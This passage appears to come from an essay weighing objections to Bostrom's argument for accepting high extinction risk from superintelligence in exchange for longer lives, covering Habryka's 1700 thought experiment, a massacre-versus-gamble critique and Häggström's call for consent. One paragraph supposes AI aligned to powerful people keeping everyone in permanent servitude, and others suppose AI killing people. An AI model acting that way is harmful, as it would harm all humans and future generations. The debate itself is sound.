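Some readers object that superintelligence is not the only way to live longer. If other medical advances brought the yearly death rate down to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, living people would lose almost nothing by waiting, and they would have reason to wait for any reduction in risk. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but says it has been slow so far.

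Others think extinction is not the worst possible outcome. One commenter on the paper fears that powerful people will align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. This possibility matters especially to someone who wants future people to live well but does not mind whether they exist. For that person, the only loss from extinction is the deaths of people alive at the time, so concern for descendants does not change the 97% limit. But lasting servitude would harm every generation born into it, and thirty generations of misery could easily outweigh the gain from longer lives.

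In the LessWrong exchange, Habryka asked what the paper's reasoning would have implied for earlier generations. If people in 1700 had been offered 1,400-year lives at a 90% risk of extinction, then under the paper's model they should have accepted, and probably nobody alive today would have been born. Most people would be glad that their ancestors refused. This does not prove that refusing would have been right, since people tend to be pleased about whatever led to their existence, but it does show that the calculation leaves out much of what people care about.

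Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom allows *p* to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter pointed out that killing 97% of people for certain, so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, would then score the same as a 97% risk of killing everyone. The scores differ if three later generations also count and the survivors' descendants refill the world. The massacre then leaves 282 years of life per person now alive (42 for the survivors and 240 for descendants), while the gamble leaves an expected 49 (3% of 1,640). The massacre is obviously monstrous, and the commenter concluded that anyone with even slight concern for future generations should think the gamble worse still.

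Bostrom answered that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that the massacre would treat people very unequally. These are fair reasons not to treat the massacre and the gamble as morally equivalent. But someone who cares about descendants can reject both, the massacre because it is murder and the gamble because it would probably leave no descendants.

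In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who cares about future generations himself, objects that Bostrom considers people's concern for others only when those others are already alive. He also thinks most people's preferences are very different from a wish for as many good years as possible. He expects that if people were asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would reject even 1% and find the question absurd.

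If he is right, they could be refusing for several reasons. Somebody who counts only their own years and would accept no more than a 1% risk must think that 1,360 extra years are worth less than five months of their present life. Perhaps some people do, and one commenter on Bostrom's paper noted that societies give extreme longevity no priority. Others might value the longer life as much as doubling the 40 years they have left. If they counted only themselves, they would accept a risk of up to 50%, and it would take concern for roughly 49 later generations to lower that limit to 1%. People might also refuse to put everyone's children in danger, or not believe the offer.

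Häggström admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree before anyone builds superintelligence would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent. He criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. Bostrom had told Kulveit that working out the consequences of a choice does not settle who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds of an operation and leave the decision to the patient. But only people now alive could take part in a worldwide vote, so the interests of Maya's son would count only to the extent that voters cared about him.
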